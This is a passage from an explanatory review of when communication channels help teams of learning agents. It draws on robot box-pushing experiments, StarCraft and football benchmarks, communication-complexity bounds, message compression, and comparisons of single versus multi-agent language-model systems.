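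The additions helped most in tasks that needed them. In one, robots attached to boxes had to work out from their communication links whether they were pushing one large box or two small ones. With a quarter of each observation made random, a method called DGN cleared 96 per cent of the boxes, up from 60 per cent. In another, four identical drones had to spread out to find a target, and giving them identity numbers cut IC3Net's average search from 13.3 to 10.1 steps.

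Identical drones can sometimes separate without either remedy. If they choose actions at random from the same probabilities, they will soon make different choices, and a drone that remembers its last action then has different information from the others. This stops working if every drone always takes its most probable action, as agents commonly do after training.

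## Do agents with a channel learn harder tasks in experiments?

To test whether a channel helps, researchers train one team with it and a silent team without it, then compare their scores after the same amount of experience. The channel helps with a harder task if the team that has it learns something the silent team does not. The silent team has to be trained well, because any channel looks useful next to a badly trained team.

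### Early experiments, 1993 to 2021

In an early experiment, Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared simulated hunters that told each other what they saw with hunters that did not. The hunters chased randomly moving prey on a grid, and each saw only the prey within a fixed range. For two hunters, the effect of sharing depended on that range. With the longest range, hunters that shared caught prey sooner both during and after training. With the shortest, sharing slowed training and made no difference afterwards, because a hunter could not stay with the prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

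Tan also tried a version in which two hunters had to close in on the prey together. Hunters that kept track of each other started slowly, because each partner a hunter tracks multiplies the number of situations it has to learn about. But they eventually performed better than independent hunters ever did.

Matarić (1997) tested communication on two real six-legged robots that had to push a box towards a light. The box was too large for either robot to deliver alone. Each robot could feel the box with its whiskers and sense the direction of the light, but it could not detect its partner or the angle of the box. The robots pooled their readings by radio and took turns choosing an action for both. They learned the desired strategy in more than 85 per cent of trials, after 7.3 minutes on average.

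In a second experiment, four robots collected pucks and broadcast their rewards to any robot nearby, so a robot that made way for another received some of the credit. The robots learned to give way and to report where the pucks were. The radio therefore helped with dividing credit as well as with hidden state. Matarić called communication the key to making box-pushing learnable, but did not report a comparison with a pair that could not communicate.

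Khan and Gini (2021), in *Learning to Cooperate using Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent System*, trained pairs of simulated robots both with and without a communication channel. The two robots had to find a load, lift it together and carry it to a goal, and they dropped it if they moved in different directions. Each robot knew its own position and the positions of the load and the goal. With the channel on, it also received its partner's coordinates. The researchers fixed the format of these messages, so the robots did not have to learn a protocol.

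| Grid | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 | Learned in 100,000 iterations | Learned in 200,000 |
| 5 × 5 | Learned in 200,000 | Learned, but took longer |
| 8 × 6 | Failed after 1,000,000 | Learned in about 1,000,000 |

The channel slowed learning on the small grids, probably because it gave the neural network more inputs, but only the pair of robots with a channel learned the task on the largest grid. A partner could be in any of 48 cells there instead of 12, so a report of its position carried more information. However, the study had few runs, each limited to a million iterations, so the pair without a channel might have succeeded with more training. Khan and Gini call their evidence inconclusive.

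### Three benchmarks with and without messages

*HiComm*, from June 2026, compares teams that communicate with teams that don't on three much larger tasks. In the first, CAGE Challenge 4, six attackers break into a simulated company network while five defenders follow a fixed policy. Each attacker has information only about the machines it has discovered. Researchers normally use this benchmark to train the defenders, but here the attackers are learning, so a higher score means more damage. The second, SMACv2, is a set of StarCraft battles in which five units fight five computer-controlled enemies and each unit sees only what is within its sight range. In the third, three footballers try to score against two defenders and a goalkeeper.

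The paper compares three channels. In CACOM, agents broadcast a short summary and then write a separate message for each receiver. In T2MAC, agents choose whom to address, and receivers give more weight to messages that look informative. In the paper's own design, an agent picks a topic, such as one part of the network, and asks one teammate about it. The teammate sends back a single unprocessed item from its observations.

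Two further teams represent the extremes of communication, one with no messages and one in which every agent receives everything its teammates see. Agents in the team without messages keep the same message inputs as the others, filled with zeros, so their networks have no fewer inputs.

The table gives average scores for two training algorithms. IPPO trains each agent with its own estimate of future reward, and MAPPO trains the agents with a central estimate based on all their information.

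| Scores with IPPO / MAPPO | Network attack | StarCraft, Protoss | StarCraft, Terran | StarCraft, Zerg | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 1,436 / 990 | 14.5 / 14.8 | 14.4 / 13.6 | 11.4 / 12.3 | 0.70 / 0.79 |
| CACOM | 1,517 / 1,692 | 15.6 / 16.0 | 15.6 / 14.7 | 12.3 / 13.1 | 0.73 / 0.83 |
| T2MAC | 1,623 / 1,554 | 15.2 / 15.6 | 15.3 / 14.4 | 12.3 / 12.7 | 0.73 / 0.85 |
| Queries | 1,527 / 1,941 | 16.3 / 16.7 | 16.4 / 15.6 | 13.5 / 13.9 | 0.76 / 0.86 |
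| Full observation | 1,763 / 2,110 | 17.1 / 17.4 | 17.2 / 16.4 | 14.3 / 14.9 | 0.79 / 0.89 |

In all ten comparisons, agents performed better with any of the channels than without communication. In StarCraft and football, queries closed 62 to 73 per cent of the performance gap between no communication and full observation. Queries also used the least data. With MAPPO, each agent received 4 to 14 kilobytes per episode through queries, 21 to 47 through CACOM and 95 to 169 through T2MAC. Full observation used 139 to 382 kilobytes in StarCraft and football, and more than 8,400 in the network attack.

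Some of these differences are small. In football with MAPPO, the silent team won 59 per cent of its test matches, the team with queries 66 per cent and the team with full observation 69 per cent. Those figures correspond to 19, 21 and 22 wins in 32 matches, and the published scores have no error bars.

The largest gain is in the network attack, where queries almost doubled the MAPPO score, from 990 to 1,941. However, queries did little for the hardest part of the task, which is to complete a chain of five stages, from discovering a machine to disabling the service it runs. Over 100 episodes, the silent team completed 232 of these chains, the team with queries 246, and attackers with full observation 497. Most of the extra points therefore probably came from simpler kinds of disruption.

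### How good was the silent team?

The silent attackers scored 990 with MAPPO but 1,436 with IPPO, although they had the same task and the same information. Queries therefore added 951 points with MAPPO and only 91 with IPPO. The best team with queries outscored the best silent team by 505 points, or 35 per cent.

The StarCraft results depend on the algorithm too. *HiComm* also includes tests with QMIX, which combines the agents' separate value estimates into one estimate for the team. These are the percentages of battles won:

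| Team | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, IPPO | 53 | 56 | 38 |
| Queries, IPPO | 69 | 72 | 53 |
| No messages, QMIX | 69 | 69 | 44 |
| CACOM, QMIX | 53 | 69 | 46 |
| T2MAC, QMIX | 50 | 66 | 44 |
| Queries, QMIX | 78 | 81 | 56 |

For the Protoss team, switching from IPPO to QMIX without messages raised the win rate by 16 points, as much as adding queries to IPPO did. An experiment with only IPPO would not have shown that a different algorithm could produce the same gain without a channel.

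With QMIX, CACOM and T2MAC brought almost no benefit, and the Protoss team's result fell by 16 points with CACOM and 19 with T2MAC. The papers that introduced the two methods also tested them with QMIX, so an unfamiliar algorithm cannot explain these results. The change of game may explain them, because *HiComm* had to adapt both methods to the newer version of StarCraft and kept CACOM's published settings for the older one.

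A poorly designed channel can also lower a team's score in the network attack. The researchers trained seven altered versions of the query channel with each algorithm, and nine of the fourteen teams scored below the silent team. When the network that writes the queries received no training, the MAPPO team scored 618, while the silent team scored 990. With IPPO, passing each answer through a small extra encoding network cut the score from 1,527 to 844, while the silent team scored 1,436. An agent with a bad channel has to learn to ignore it, and these agents evidently had not done so by the end of training.

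### One network for several tasks

*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2026) compares its own method, Multi-task Communication Skills (MCS), with four methods in which agents do not communicate. MCS trains one network on several related tasks at once. Each agent condenses its observation into a message of ten numbers, and MCS drops messages that the network scores below a threshold for importance. The receiver uses the remaining messages to decide which parts of its own observation to focus on. An extra training goal favours messages that predict what the sender will do.

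They used five series of tasks. In two of them, agents collect objects on a grid, and one agent can pick up a diamond only while another stands on the button of the same colour. Two more series are StarCraft battles with armies of different sizes, and the last is football. RIT and DT2GS also train one network per series, but the remaining methods train a new one for each task. The table gives the average percentage of wins:

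| Method | Messages | Collecting, 2 agents | Collecting, 3 agents | Marines | Stalkers and Zealots | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCS | Yes | 98 | 98 | 68 | 91 | 78 |
| RIT | No | 99 | 83 | 21 | 41 | 4 |
| DT2GS | No | 3 | 47 | 69 | 34 | 67 |
| MAT | No | 57 | 16 | 39 | 37 | 45 |
| HMASD | No | 40 | 56 | 54 | 13 | 34 |
| TGCNet | Yes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| MAIC | Yes | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

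MCS beat every silent method in three series and tied with the best one in the other two. No silent method did well in every series. RIT nearly always won the collecting tasks but lost almost every football match, while DT2GS did well at football but poorly at collecting with two collectors. MCS's lead over the best silent method in each series ranged from 0 to 50 points.

In the series with three collectors, the channel may have made learning more reliable without enabling agents to learn any new tasks. RIT averaged 83 per cent on each task, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 43 percentage points. Six runs would produce those figures if five succeeded and one failed completely.

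In the learning curves for two collectors, MCS led for about the first 600,000 of a million steps, and then RIT caught up. The November 2025 preprint by Zhu and colleagues reports that the teams without a channel each struggled differently in the battles with Stalkers and Zealots. RIT levelled off early at a low win rate, HMASD collapsed after about a million steps, and DT2GS started to improve only after about three million of the five million steps. A longer experiment might have narrowed the gap with DT2GS.

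That gap also differs between the two versions of the study. DT2GS won 55 per cent of these battles in the preprint and 34 per cent in the published paper, while MCS won 91 or 92 per cent in both. The agents with a channel clearly won more often in both versions, but the size of their lead is uncertain by about 20 points.

### Differences that have nothing to do with messages

A team that communicates usually has more network inputs than a silent one, which can slow learning and make a useful channel look useless. *HiComm* gives both teams' networks the same number of inputs by filling the silent team's message inputs with zeros, but zeros are easy to ignore.

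A team with a channel also has more parameters, which could help it even if the messages were useless. The altered query channels suggest that extra parameters alone are not enough, since most had about as many as the original channel and still scored below teams that didn't communicate. Pina and colleagues' tests of larger networks without communication also suggest this.

Zhu and colleagues removed the threshold and the extra training goal from MCS, but never the messages. MCS also differs from RIT and DT2GS in its whole design. Its advantage over several methods without communication is therefore weaker evidence that messages help than a comparison of the same network with and without them would be. The methods also had equal experience but unequal computation. In the Marine series, MCS trained for 23 hours and DT2GS for 7.

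Comparing different designs can also wrongly suggest that communication hurts a team. MAT, which sends no messages, won 37 per cent of the battles with Stalkers and Zealots, while TGCNet and MAIC, which do, won almost none. Zhu and colleagues attribute the two methods' low win rates to training on a single batch of experience at a time, which makes poor use of rare successes.

Unequal tuning may also have contributed to MCS's lead, because researchers tend to spend more effort on their own method. In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues adjusted two settings of MCS separately for each series. In the published version, they fixed one setting and changed the other only for the Marines. MCS's win rates fell by a percentage point or less, so this tuning explains little of its lead. It is less clear whether the methods without a channel would have improved with similar tuning, since their settings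 came partly from earlier papers.

Finally, a benchmark may not need messages. RIT's 99 per cent with two collectors left almost nothing for a channel to add, even though those tasks require two agents to act together. One can check this by training a team that sees everything and comparing it with the silent team. In the network attack with IPPO, the silent team earned 81 per cent of the fully observing team's score, so even a perfect channel had little room to improve on it.

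This check can fail if the extra information makes learning harder, as may have happened in Liu and colleagues' Grid3x3 experiments. When Khan and Gini trained eight robots that saw the whole 8 × 6 grid, one group never delivered its load. A low score with full observation therefore doesn't prove that teammates have no useful information to share.

### What predicts a gain

*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) reviewed 29 publications and found no communication method that was best for every problem. The tasks are a better guide to when a channel will help.

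The most reliable sign that a channel will help is that a teammate knows something that would change an agent's decision and that the agent cannot find out for itself. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test of this situation, in which only some agents know the right answer. Agents learned to cooperate only when they had a channel. Those that had to learn their messages like any other action learned more slowly and ended with a lower score than those whose messages came from a shared effort to infer the state.

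More messages don't help if they carry little of this information. In the Marine series, MCS tended to do better with a higher threshold, which removed most of the messages, and a method without communication also matched MCS there. The same high threshold lowered the win rate with two collectors, in football and in the battles with Stalkers and Zealots.

Agents can sometimes manage without a channel even in tasks that need tight synchronisation. Ge and Ji (2024), in *Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied 15 agents that push a box and cannot sense one another. When the agents explore at random, they push from opposite sides and the box hardly moves. Ge and Ji gave all the agents the same random number at every step, along with a table that turned it into probabilities for each push. The share of steps in which the box moved a reasonable distance rose from about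 22 to 90 per cent, and the agents found efficient routes to the goal sooner.

The random number contains nothing that any agent has observed, but it would still help the two robots that must lift a load in the same step. If both use the same random number to choose among their five actions, they lift together once in 5 steps on average, instead of once in 25 when they choose independently. Neither robot could learn from it whether the other's latch is open. Agents that must synchronise therefore need a channel only when the right moment or the right action depends on what one agent knows privately.

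The gap between teams that communicate and teams that don't often widens as tasks get larger, as it did in Khan and Gini's grids. In battles with Stalkers and Zealots, MAT, which has no channel, won 83 per cent of the easiest and 2 per cent of the hardest, while MCS, which has one, won 96 and 82 per cent. The Marine series doesn't show this pattern. In its largest battle, ten units against eleven, DT2GS won 78 per cent without a channel and MCS won 67, a difference within the margin of error. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DT2GS does well in large battles because it divides each one into smaller subtasks, which it can do without messages.

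## How much must agents say, and must they keep talking after training?

When sending messages carries no penalty, agents can report everything they observe, and no other protocol does better. But they rarely need to share that much. In *HiComm*'s StarCraft and football tests, short queries closed most of the gap to full observation with a few per cent of the data. The amount needed depends on what the receiver has to decide.

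### Counting the bits

Andrew Yao began the study of communication complexity in 1979. In his model, two parties each hold a string of *n* bits and want to compute something that depends on both strings. The communication complexity is the smallest number of bits they must exchange in the worst case, regardless of how long they spend computing. One party can always send its whole string, but far fewer bits are often enough.

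Suppose each end of the load has 20 latches, and the robots can lift it only if all 40 are open. One robot needs 20 bits to report the state of each latch at its end. But the other robot only needs to know whether they are all open, which takes one bit.

Some questions are harder to answer with short messages. Suppose two robots each have a map of 1,000 cells, marked free or blocked, and want to know whether their maps are identical. A protocol that is always right needs at least 1,000 bits in the worst case. If the robots accept a tiny risk of error, they need far fewer. They use random numbers agreed in advance to pick the same random set of cells. Robot 1 then sends one bit to tell robot 2 whether the number of blocked cells in that set is odd or even on its map. If the maps differ, robot 2 gets a different answer from its own map half the time. After 20 bits, each for a new random set,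 the chance of missing a difference is below one in a million.

Randomness doesn't always reduce the communication needed. To tell whether their maps agree in slightly more or slightly less than half the cells, the robots must exchange a number of bits proportional to the size of the map, even if they are allowed to be wrong sometimes. The size of an observation is therefore a poor guide to how much of it an agent must send.

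### What silence costs

Yao's measure gives the length of the messages but not their value to the team. Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, derived a lower bound on what a team loses by staying silent. It depends on the information gap *I*, which is how uncertain an agent still is about its own best action after seeing its own observation. Measured in bits, the bound is

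loss from silence ≥ Δ/(1 − γ) × the sum over agents of max(*I* − 1, 0)/log₂|A|

Here |A| is the agent's number of actions, Δ is the least reward the team loses for each agent that acts wrongly, and γ is the discount factor (not the observability margin of earlier sections). The derivation has three steps:

1. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns uncertainty into a minimum error rate P. It states that h(P) + P log₂(|A| − 1) ≥ *I*, where h(P) is the uncertainty about whether the agent is right. Since h(P) is at most one bit, P is at least (*I* − 1)/log₂|A|.
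2. Each error costs the team at least Δ.
3. Adding up the discounted losses over all future steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

For example, suppose a load is in one of eight places, and robot 2 must go to it but cannot see it. The robot's information gap is three bits, so the formula gives an error rate of at least (3 − 1)/3, or 67 per cent. A robot that guesses at random is wrong 87.5 per cent of the time.

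The bound is much weaker when agents have few actions. With two actions the gap can never exceed one bit, so the bound is always zero. Suppose the robots at the load with one latch at each end can only lift or wait. A robot has one bit of uncertainty when its own latch is open and none when it is shut, so the average is half a bit. The formula shows only that the loss from silence is at least zero, although a channel would raise the robots' average from 0 to 0.25 points per step. Keeping h(P) in Fano's inequality, instead of replacing it with one bit, gives a minimum error rate of 11 per cent, which is still below the true rate of 25 per cent.

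Amoh and colleagues also give a formula for two actions, P ≥ 1/2 − √(*I*/2), but it cannot be right. An agent that already knows its best action has a gap of zero, and the formula implies that this agent would be wrong at least half the time.

The main bound assumes that the state determines the best joint action and that losses add up over the agents that act wrongly. It compares silence with the best that fully informed agents could do, so a learned protocol that conveys only some of the missing information may gain less. The third step treats the immediate loss from a wrong action as a lower limit on the total loss. This holds for the latched load, where actions do not affect the latches, but it can fail if a wrong action leads to a better state.

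### Training messages for their effect on decisions

In the same paper, Amoh and colleagues train agents to send messages that improve the receiver's decisions. The training program estimates the value of the receiver's best action with the message and with a blank in its place. It rewards the sender for the difference, so the sender gets no reward for an informative message that doesn't change the receiver's decision.

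Their main test was a simulated hospital with three specialists and 100 patients. Each specialist saw only the risks in its own field and chose low-, medium- or high-intensity treatment. In the later of two sets of runs, specialists without messages scored −81.6 on average, and three of their ten runs collapsed. Specialists with ordinary learned messages scored 21.0, and those with the new training goal scored 25.5 or 29.3, depending on the settings. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the specialists send messages.

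Results on other tasks were mixed. When five agents had to spread out over a set of targets, a method without messages did better than the new method, but with eight agents it did worse. Scores on this task varied widely between runs. On four older StarCraft maps, the new method won 59 to 78 per cent of battles, compared with 45 to 65 per cent for agents that sent ordinary messages and 31 to 52 per cent for agents that sent none.

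Amoh and colleagues also varied the length of the messages:

| Numbers per message | Hospital score | StarCraft battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −56.2 | 69% |
| 8 | −48.3 | 78% |
| 16 | −47.8 | 77% |
| 32 | −49.1 | 75% |

Eight numbers were enough in both tasks, and longer messages brought no clear benefit.

### Compression that keeps what the task needs

Task-oriented compression merges any observations that call for the same response, whereas ordinary compression is designed to let the receiver reconstruct the original data as closely as possible. Mostaani, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Task-Based Information Compression for Multi-Agent Communication Problems with Channel Rate Constraints*, tested task-oriented compression on two agents that had to meet at a goal on a grid of 64 cells. Each agent saw only its own position. The team earned 10 points if both entered the goal in the same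 step and 1 point if only one did, and either event ended the task.

A full report of a position takes six bits. To shorten it, the algorithm works in three stages:

1. It trains a central controller that sees both positions, and records how much reward to expect from each pair.
2. It averages these values over the partner's possible positions, which gives one value for each cell. It then sorts the cells into groups with similar values, four groups for a two-bit message.
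3. It trains the two agents to act on their own position and the partner's group number.

With two bits per step, the agents came within 1 per cent of the best possible reward. Two other schemes, one that used conventional compression of positions and one that learned messages and actions together, fell 20 to 30 per cent short. The grouping works because an agent only needs to know how soon its partner can reach the goal. Two cells on opposite sides of the goal can share a message if they are equally far from it, whereas conventional compression would give them different messages.

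With only one bit, however, the new scheme did worse than both alternatives, even though one bit is enough in principle. Mostaani and colleagues describe a hand-written rule in which each agent waits beside the goal until it hears that the other has arrived, and then both enter. Each agent only has to report "arrived" or "not yet".

Grouping by value can also merge observations that the receiver needs to tell apart. If a load is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and is worth 1 point either way, the two observations have the same value but require opposite actions. An algorithm that grouped observations only by value could give them the same message. Mostaani and colleagues' guarantee excludes such cases because it holds only when the merged observations behave like the states of an ordinary decision problem.

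The first stage also takes a lot of computation for large teams. Each extra agent on this grid multiplies the number of combinations to learn by 320 (64 positions times five actions). In *Task-Oriented Communication Design at Scale*, Mostaani, Vu and colleagues (2023) avoid this by learning the values with two agents and reusing them to design messages for a larger team. The computation for that stage then doesn't depend on team size, provided the rewards and observations meet certain conditions.

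### Narrower and noisier channels

*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* compresses messages, each a list of ten numbers, without taking the task into account. It uses a standard signal-processing method that rewrites the list as a sum of waves, drops some of the waves and rebuilds an approximate list at the receiving end. Agents still learned with messages cut to between 80 and 20 per cent of their original size, though scores fell as compression increased. On one StarCraft map, agents with compressed messages still did far better than agents with no messages.

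These agents trained with the compression in place, so they could adapt to it. The compression also removed the same information from a given message every time. With random noise, by contrast, the receiver cannot tell which messages are wrong.

The latched load illustrates how noise lowers a team's score. Suppose each robot reports its latch with one bit, and lifts if its own latch is open and the bit it receives is "open". If a fraction *q* of the bits arrive flipped, the team averages (1 − 4*q* + 2*q*²)/4 points per step. This is 0.25 with no errors and 0.155 with 10 per cent of bits flipped. At 29 per cent, the robots would do as well by never lifting. If they send each bit three times and go with the majority, a 10 per cent error rate falls to 2.8 per cent, and the average recovers to 0.22. Agents therefore have to send more bits when the channel is noisy, and a protocol compressed to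 the minimum has no repetition to correct errors.

As the survey by Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues shows, researchers have rarely tested learned protocols with lost messages.

### Training together, acting apart

Many teams of agents can communicate during training but not after deployment. The usual approach is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm uses every agent's observations and actions, and often the true state. Each agent's policy takes only that agent's own history as input, so the designer can discard the centralised components after training.

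With the latched load, a trainer with access to all the information can distinguish a lift that failed because a latch was shut from one that failed because the other robot waited. It can then avoid penalizing a robot for its teammate's mistake. It can also track how each robot's policy is changing, which makes the moving target problem easier.

None of this gives the robots new information when they act. Silent robots still average 0 at best, however good the trainer is. The trainer may even favour a plan the robots cannot carry out, such as lifting only when both latches are open.

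### Phasing the messages out

A team can also use a channel during training and lose it gradually. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, developed a method called TACO that works as follows:

1. Each agent's network condenses its history into a list of numbers. Attention combines the teammates' lists into one incoming message, *v*.
2. A second network tries to predict this message from the agent's own history alone. Call the prediction *v*′.
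3. The agent acts on a mixture, α*v*′ + (1 − α)*v*.
4. The weight α rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the agent ends up acting on its own prediction.

The training also favours messages that are easy to predict.

Li and colleagues compared TACO with QMIX, in which agents send no messages, and with a version of QMIX with a permanent communication channel. On two of the easier StarCraft maps, the channel made little difference. On four very hard maps, the permanent channel helped a great deal, and TACO matched or beat it even though its agents no longer sent messages by the end of training. TACO also did better than permanent channels in three football tasks. Each result comes from only four runs.

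The gradual change mattered. In a variant without it, the agents relied fully on real messages throughout training while the second network learned to predict them. These agents learned more slowly and performed worse on the map where Li and colleagues tested them.

At the end of training, a TACO agent has no more information than a silent agent, because its prediction depends only on its own history. Its advantage over QMIX must therefore come from finding a better policy for acting without messages. Removing a channel cannot raise the best achievable score, so where TACO beat the team with a permanent channel, that team had not learned to use its messages well.

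Li and colleagues warn that the method may fail when the agents' observations are unrelated. The latched load is an example, because each latch is open or shut independently of the other. A robot's best estimate of the probability that its teammate's latch is open is therefore always one half. On the StarCraft maps, nearby units see many of the same things, which makes their messages much easier to predict.

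### How often must learners exchange data?

Agents may also need a communication channel to learn at all, for instance when the team's rewards and the other agents' actions are kept in a shared store. In *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints*, Xiong and Singh (2026) studied how rarely agents can access such a store and still learn.

Between visits, an agent must learn from old data. The standard correction is importance sampling. If a robot's old policy lifted 20 per cent of the time and its new one lifts 40 per cent of the time, each recorded lift counts double. The correction becomes unreliable as the policies diverge. If the old policy lifted only 1 per cent of the time and the new one lifts half the time, a single recorded lift counts 50 times.

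Xiong and Singh solve this by predicting the drift. At each communication round, the agents use their current estimates to work out what their policies will probably be after each of the next several updates. They collect data with each predicted policy and share all of it at once. Later updates use data from a policy close to the current one.

The algorithm makes roughly 2/ε updates to reach a point where no agent can gain more than about ε by changing its own policy. One round of data can be used for up to about ε^(−1/4) updates, so the agents need about ε^(−3/4) rounds. Each round takes about 1/ε² samples per policy, for a total of about ε^(−11/4). For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 32 rounds and 316,000 samples. Among the earlier methods with the same kind of guarantee in Xiong and Singh's comparison, the best needed 1/ε² rounds times the number of joint actions, which is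 10,000 rounds per joint action at this ε.

The bound limits the number of rounds but not the amount of data in each, which can be very large. Every agent also sees the full state, so the result does not cover hidden or divided information. It assumes a clear margin between the best and second-best actions throughout learning. Like Liu and Zhang's equilibria, the learned policies may be far from the team optimum.

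In a test game with three agents, each with ten actions, ten rounds of communication spread over 5,000 episodes worked as well as communicating after every episode. In harder tasks, agents that exchanged data a tenth as often learned more slowly but reached similar final scores. In StarCraft, however, Xiong and Singh introduced long gaps between exchanges only after the team was winning 30 per cent of its battles, because learning might otherwise not get started.

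### Which tasks need a lasting channel?

Agents still need to communicate after training if one agent's best action depends on something that only a teammate can currently observe and that the agent cannot predict from its own history, as with the latched load.

Agents need to communicate only during training if the difficulty is in agreeing on a joint plan. Two robots that get the same reward for pushing a load left or right, for example, have nothing to tell each other once both have learned to push left. Agents can also stop communicating after training if their observations overlap enough for each to work out what its teammates would have told it.

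Agents can sometimes wait instead of sending messages. In the meeting task, both agents could wait beside the goal until a partner starting from the farthest cell would have arrived, and then enter together. If that cell is ten steps away, they always enter on the tenth step, and with a discount factor of 0.9 their 10 points are worth 3.9. Two agents that start four steps away and can talk would enter on the fourth step and earn 7.3.

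Whether agents need messages can also depend on the penalty for mistakes. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* includes a hunting task like the one Pina and colleagues used, with a penalty when an agent attempts a capture alone. With a penalty of 0.5 per team member, agents learned the task without messages. With penalties of 0.75 and 1, only some of the teams with messages succeeded. These teams kept their channel throughout, so it is unclear whether they needed the messages to hunt or only to learn how. Phasing the messages out, as TACO does, could help answer this.

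## Do the gains carry over to teams of language models?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It becomes an agent when it is given instructions (a prompt) and tools such as a web browser. Two such agents can cooperate without first inventing a code. If one robot sends "my latch is shut", another robot run by a language model can act on the message the first time it receives it. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) ground their agents in a human-defined language because protocols that agents develop from scratch are often inefficient or impossible to interpret. Language models can also address one another without special training. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), agents running Gemini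 3.1 Pro or Gemma 4 addressed a named teammate in about 44 per cent of recorded steps.

But messages in ordinary language can add up to a lot of text. If seven agents each write 300 tokens per round and read everything the others write, the team reads 12,600 tokens per round. The messages each agent reads take up room in its context, the text a model can take into account at once. A message may also be wrong, because a language model can state a guess as confidently as a fact.

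Part of a message can also go missing unnoticed. If the last three of ten instructions are lost, the other seven still read like a complete list. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that conventional computer networks use structured protocols that detect many such errors, while language-model agents exchange open-ended text that each agent interprets on its own.

### One agent or several on the same budget

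In most teams of language models, the designer only writes prompts that give each agent a role, and nobody trains the models to work together. Such teams often beat a single agent, but they usually generate more text, and a single agent might do as well if it could generate as much.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens, meaning the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They expected the single agent to do at least as well, and their argument resembles Pynadath and Tambe's proof about full reporting. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team would produce from *C*. Since the messages come from *C*, they cannot contain more information about the answer:

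I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* measures how much information one variable gives about another. A single agent could write itself the messages a team would exchange and then answer as the team's last member would, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's.

The argument assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly, but real models overlook things in long texts. Ten agents that each read 20 pages and report the relevant lines may find more of them than a single agent that reads all 200 pages. The inequality does not rule this out, because it compares the team's messages with the full context, not with the part a single agent manages to use.

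Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then that place's population. They compared a single agent with five team designs, in which agents worked through steps in order, split the question into parts, took on different roles, debated, or answered separately before a judge chose. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent correct, debaters 38.0 and agents working in order 37.6. With 100 tokens, debaters averaged 37.0 per cent and the single agent 29.0, but Tran and Kiela say that budget is too small for useful reasoning.

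Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to contradict the result. On one of the two question sets, it scored 60 per cent alone and 66 per cent in a debate, again with 500 tokens. However, the budgets were only nominally equal, because a single Gemini agent tended to stop thinking well before it had used its budget, while a team made several calls to the model and produced more visible reasoning in total. For the two models from other companies, the single agent averaged 32.5 per cent and the debaters 28.7 per cent.

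### Which tasks gain from a team?

Answering a question differs from acting in an environment over many steps. For tasks of the second kind, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four team designs. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, and kept the tools and prompts the same. In "independent" teams, the agents never exchange messages, and a final step just joins their outputs together. In "decentralised" teams, every agent debates with every other. In "centralised" teams, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back. "Hybrid" teams have an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents. The table shows the single agent's average score and how much higher or lower three of the team designs scored, as a percentage of it:

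| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, independent teams gained 2 per cent and centralised teams lost 19 per cent. Across all tasks and designs, teams lost an average of 0.3 per cent.

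Financial analysis suits a team because the work divides easily. One agent can read news about regulation, another can read company filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. Crafting is a poor fit for a team, as the task of making a stone wall shows. A single agent did it in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. No agent had private information to report, so the messages used tokens without adding information.

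Teams that exchanged messages (the decentralised column) did better in all five tasks than teams that didn't (the independent column). In web research, they scored about 35 per cent instead of 21. In financial analysis, though, the independent team achieved about three quarters of the decentralised team's gain over a single agent, so most of that gain came from splitting up the work. In crafting and software repair, messages recovered some, but not all, of what the team had lost by splitting up the work.

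This comparison does not isolate the effect of the channel. The final step in an independent team does not compare the answers or take a vote, so part of the decentralised team's lead may come from simply having a way to settle disagreements. Kim and colleagues gave each design the same maximum total number of reasoning rounds, but report that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, so some of the gain in financial analysis may also come from extra computation.

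Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 260 combinations of task, language model and design. It suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The exact threshold is uncertain because it depends on an estimated effect of team size that is not reliably different from zero, and office tasks are an exception. The statistical model explains only 37 per cent of the variation in held-out scores, although it correctly predicted the best design in 87 per cent of held-out cases. If the threshold is roughly right, today's stronger language models should gain less from teamwork on these benchmarks than the 2025 models did.

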